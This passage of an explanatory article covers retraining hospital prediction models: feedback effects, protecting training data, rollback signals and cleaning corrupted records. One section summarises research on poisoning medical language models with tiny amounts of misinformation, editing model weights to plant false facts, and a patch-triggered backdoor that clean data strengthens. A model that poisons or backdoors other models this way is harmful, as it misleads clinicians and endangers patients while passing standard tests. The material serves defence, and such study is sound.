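The same team (Adam, Chang and colleagues) looked for ways to limit the damage in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). The cut-off with the best initial F1 gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. One with a slightly lower F1 reduced this to 9%, and the model generally deteriorated less over the years. Simpler models also deteriorated less when false alarms were common. Frequent updates did more harm when the team discarded old data, so a hospital should keep its training data from before the model's release.

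Akhil Vaid and colleagues ran a larger simulation in 2023, with 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that retraining a mortality model lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the study also found one model can impair another. For instance, a kidney alert that changes treatment also changes the records a mortality model is trained on.

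These simulations don't show how large the effect is in practice, because Adam and colleagues studied a worst case in which doctors often or always followed wrong predictions and patients died as a result. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) started from a real model, CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, and used the results to set up their simulations.

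In the setting closest to CHARTwatch, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. Each retraining in this setting lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This result comes from one model at one hospital, and a more effective alert would distort the records more. Still, it suggests that a single retraining is unlikely to ruin a model, but that monthly retraining needs safeguards.

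Never retraining is also risky, because a model can become much less accurate as patients and their surroundings change (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026).

### Protecting the next training set

The hospital should log which version scored each patient, what the staff saw and which treatment followed. Without this log, nobody can later separate the 120 flagged patients from the rest. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid similarly urges health systems to track the people whom predictions affect.

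Knowing which patients were treated doesn't fully solve the problem. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment works. A model that simply includes treatment as a variable could learn that the treatment is harmful. A data scientist has to account for why some patients received it, and the records may not contain the reason.

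Another remedy is to leave some patients out of retraining. In simulations, Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged. In the deterioration example, this would remove all 120 flagged patients. The only new deteriorations left would be the 20 that the model missed, so most high-risk patients would have to come from the older data. Colacci and colleagues removed only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. In the example, this would leave 30 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated, which could make the next version overestimate the risk. The team should try each option on past data before choosing one.

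Some labels should stay independent of the model. For a diagnosis such as pneumonia, clinicians who haven't seen the model's suggestions can label a random sample of patients, perhaps 200 every three months. These labels can also be used to test the model already in use. Software is a poor substitute for this labeling. On one of the 2022 study's datasets, none of the three methods for finding labels altered by the model did better than chance.

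Independent reviewers can't determine what would have happened to a patient without treatment. For such cases, Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and immediately after she sees the prediction. Since this interrupts her work, they recommend it only for a random fraction of patients. The difference between the two opinions shows how strongly the model influences her, and the team can exclude unreliable predictions from the next update.

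### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Most corrupted data will probably come from accidents, such as a changed unit or a faulty import. In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters training data to make a model misbehave. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical language models are especially at risk because their developers train them largely on public text.

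Even a tiny amount of false training text may be enough to corrupt a medical language model. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training text of such models with misinformation. The models became more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical tests. An attacker can also alter a model directly, without changing its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The model performed about as well as before on other medical tasks.

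Adding good data can strengthen the effect of bad data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, a small image model learned from 500 handwritten digits that carried a white patch and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. When the researchers added the patch to those other digits, the model misread 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch. The model almost never misread digits without the patch.

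They attribute this to the contrast that the clean images provide. When every 0 to 4 in the training data has both a patch and a wrong label, either the digit or the patch could explain the label. The clean images rule out the digit, which leaves the patch. In principle, the same thing could happen by accident in a hospital, though nobody has shown it with clinical data. If one clinic's scanner leaves a mark on its images and that clinic mislabels them, correctly labeled images from elsewhere might lead the model to link the mark with the wrong label.

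Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in small language models, where the unwanted behaviour appeared mainly with prompts that resembled the poisoned examples. Besides checking each batch of data separately, the team should therefore test the model trained on the complete dataset and break the results down by clinic, device and source.

Three ordinary precautions help with different parts of the problem:

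| Precaution | What it achieves | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Fewer people can change the data or the model | Stop an authorized person from making a mistake |
| Logs of every change | The team can find out who changed what, and reverse it | Prevent the change, or reveal one made outside the system |
| Data provenance, a record of where each item came from | The team can remove everything from a faulty source | Show whether an item is true |

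The hospital needs an integrity check to detect an attack on the model's weights, because a log of data edits would not reveal one. The check compares the running model's digital fingerprint with that of the approved file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires a company to run such checks and to keep test systems separate from live ones.

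### Signals that should trigger a rollback

A model's measured accuracy can fall because staff act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicted. In the deterioration example, the share of flagged patients who deteriorated fell from 50% to 25% because the alerts worked. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports simulations in which effective treatment sharply lowered a model's AUC although its predictions were as good as before. A hospital that looked only at measured accuracy might abandon a model that was helping patients.

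The hospital should therefore also watch signals that don't depend on patients' outcomes. If the silent run averaged 20 alerts a day and alerts occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so fewer than 7 or more than 33 alerts in a day would rarely occur by chance. Actual counts vary more, for instance between weekdays and weekends, and the hospital can measure that variation in the silent run.

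| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff trace serious harm to an output that the change introduced | Roll back immediately |
| Daily alerts move outside the agreed range | Roll back, then look for the cause |
| Disagreement with reviewing clinicians exceeds the limit | Roll back |
| Independent labels show too many missed cases in any group | Roll back |
| The running model doesn't match the approved file | Switch it off and restore a verified copy |
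| A variable goes missing or changes units | Switch the model off, since the old version needs the same data |
| Fewer flagged patients deteriorate | Check treatment records before deciding |
| Measured accuracy rises without a change to the model | Check whether staff are recording its suggestions as diagnoses |

To test for the problem in the last row, Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the share of recorded cases that the model flags before and after its release. In the pneumonia example, this share rises from 80% to 85%, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Successful treatment lowers the share, so the two effects can also cancel out.

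The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to stop the new version without waiting for a committee. Switching it on again should require the same approval as the original change.

### What a rollback doesn't repair

Restoring the old pneumonia model takes minutes, but the 30 false diagnoses stay in the patients' charts. Other doctors may rely on them, and the next retraining will use them as labels. The hospital can't restore its record system to an earlier date, because that would erase everything staff have correctly recorded since.

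The team should use the log to list every patient the faulty version scored and keep their records out of training until someone has checked them. Clinicians then review the charts, starting with patients whose treatment may have changed, and correct each false diagnosis with a note that explains the correction. They should contact patients who may still need different care. The data scientist has to check which other models were trained on the same records, since those models may need a rollback too.

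Some records will remain unusable for this purpose even after review. If a patient recovered after an alert, nobody can know whether she would have recovered without it. Her chart is accurate and should stay as it is, but her outcome should be marked in the training data as possibly influenced by the model.
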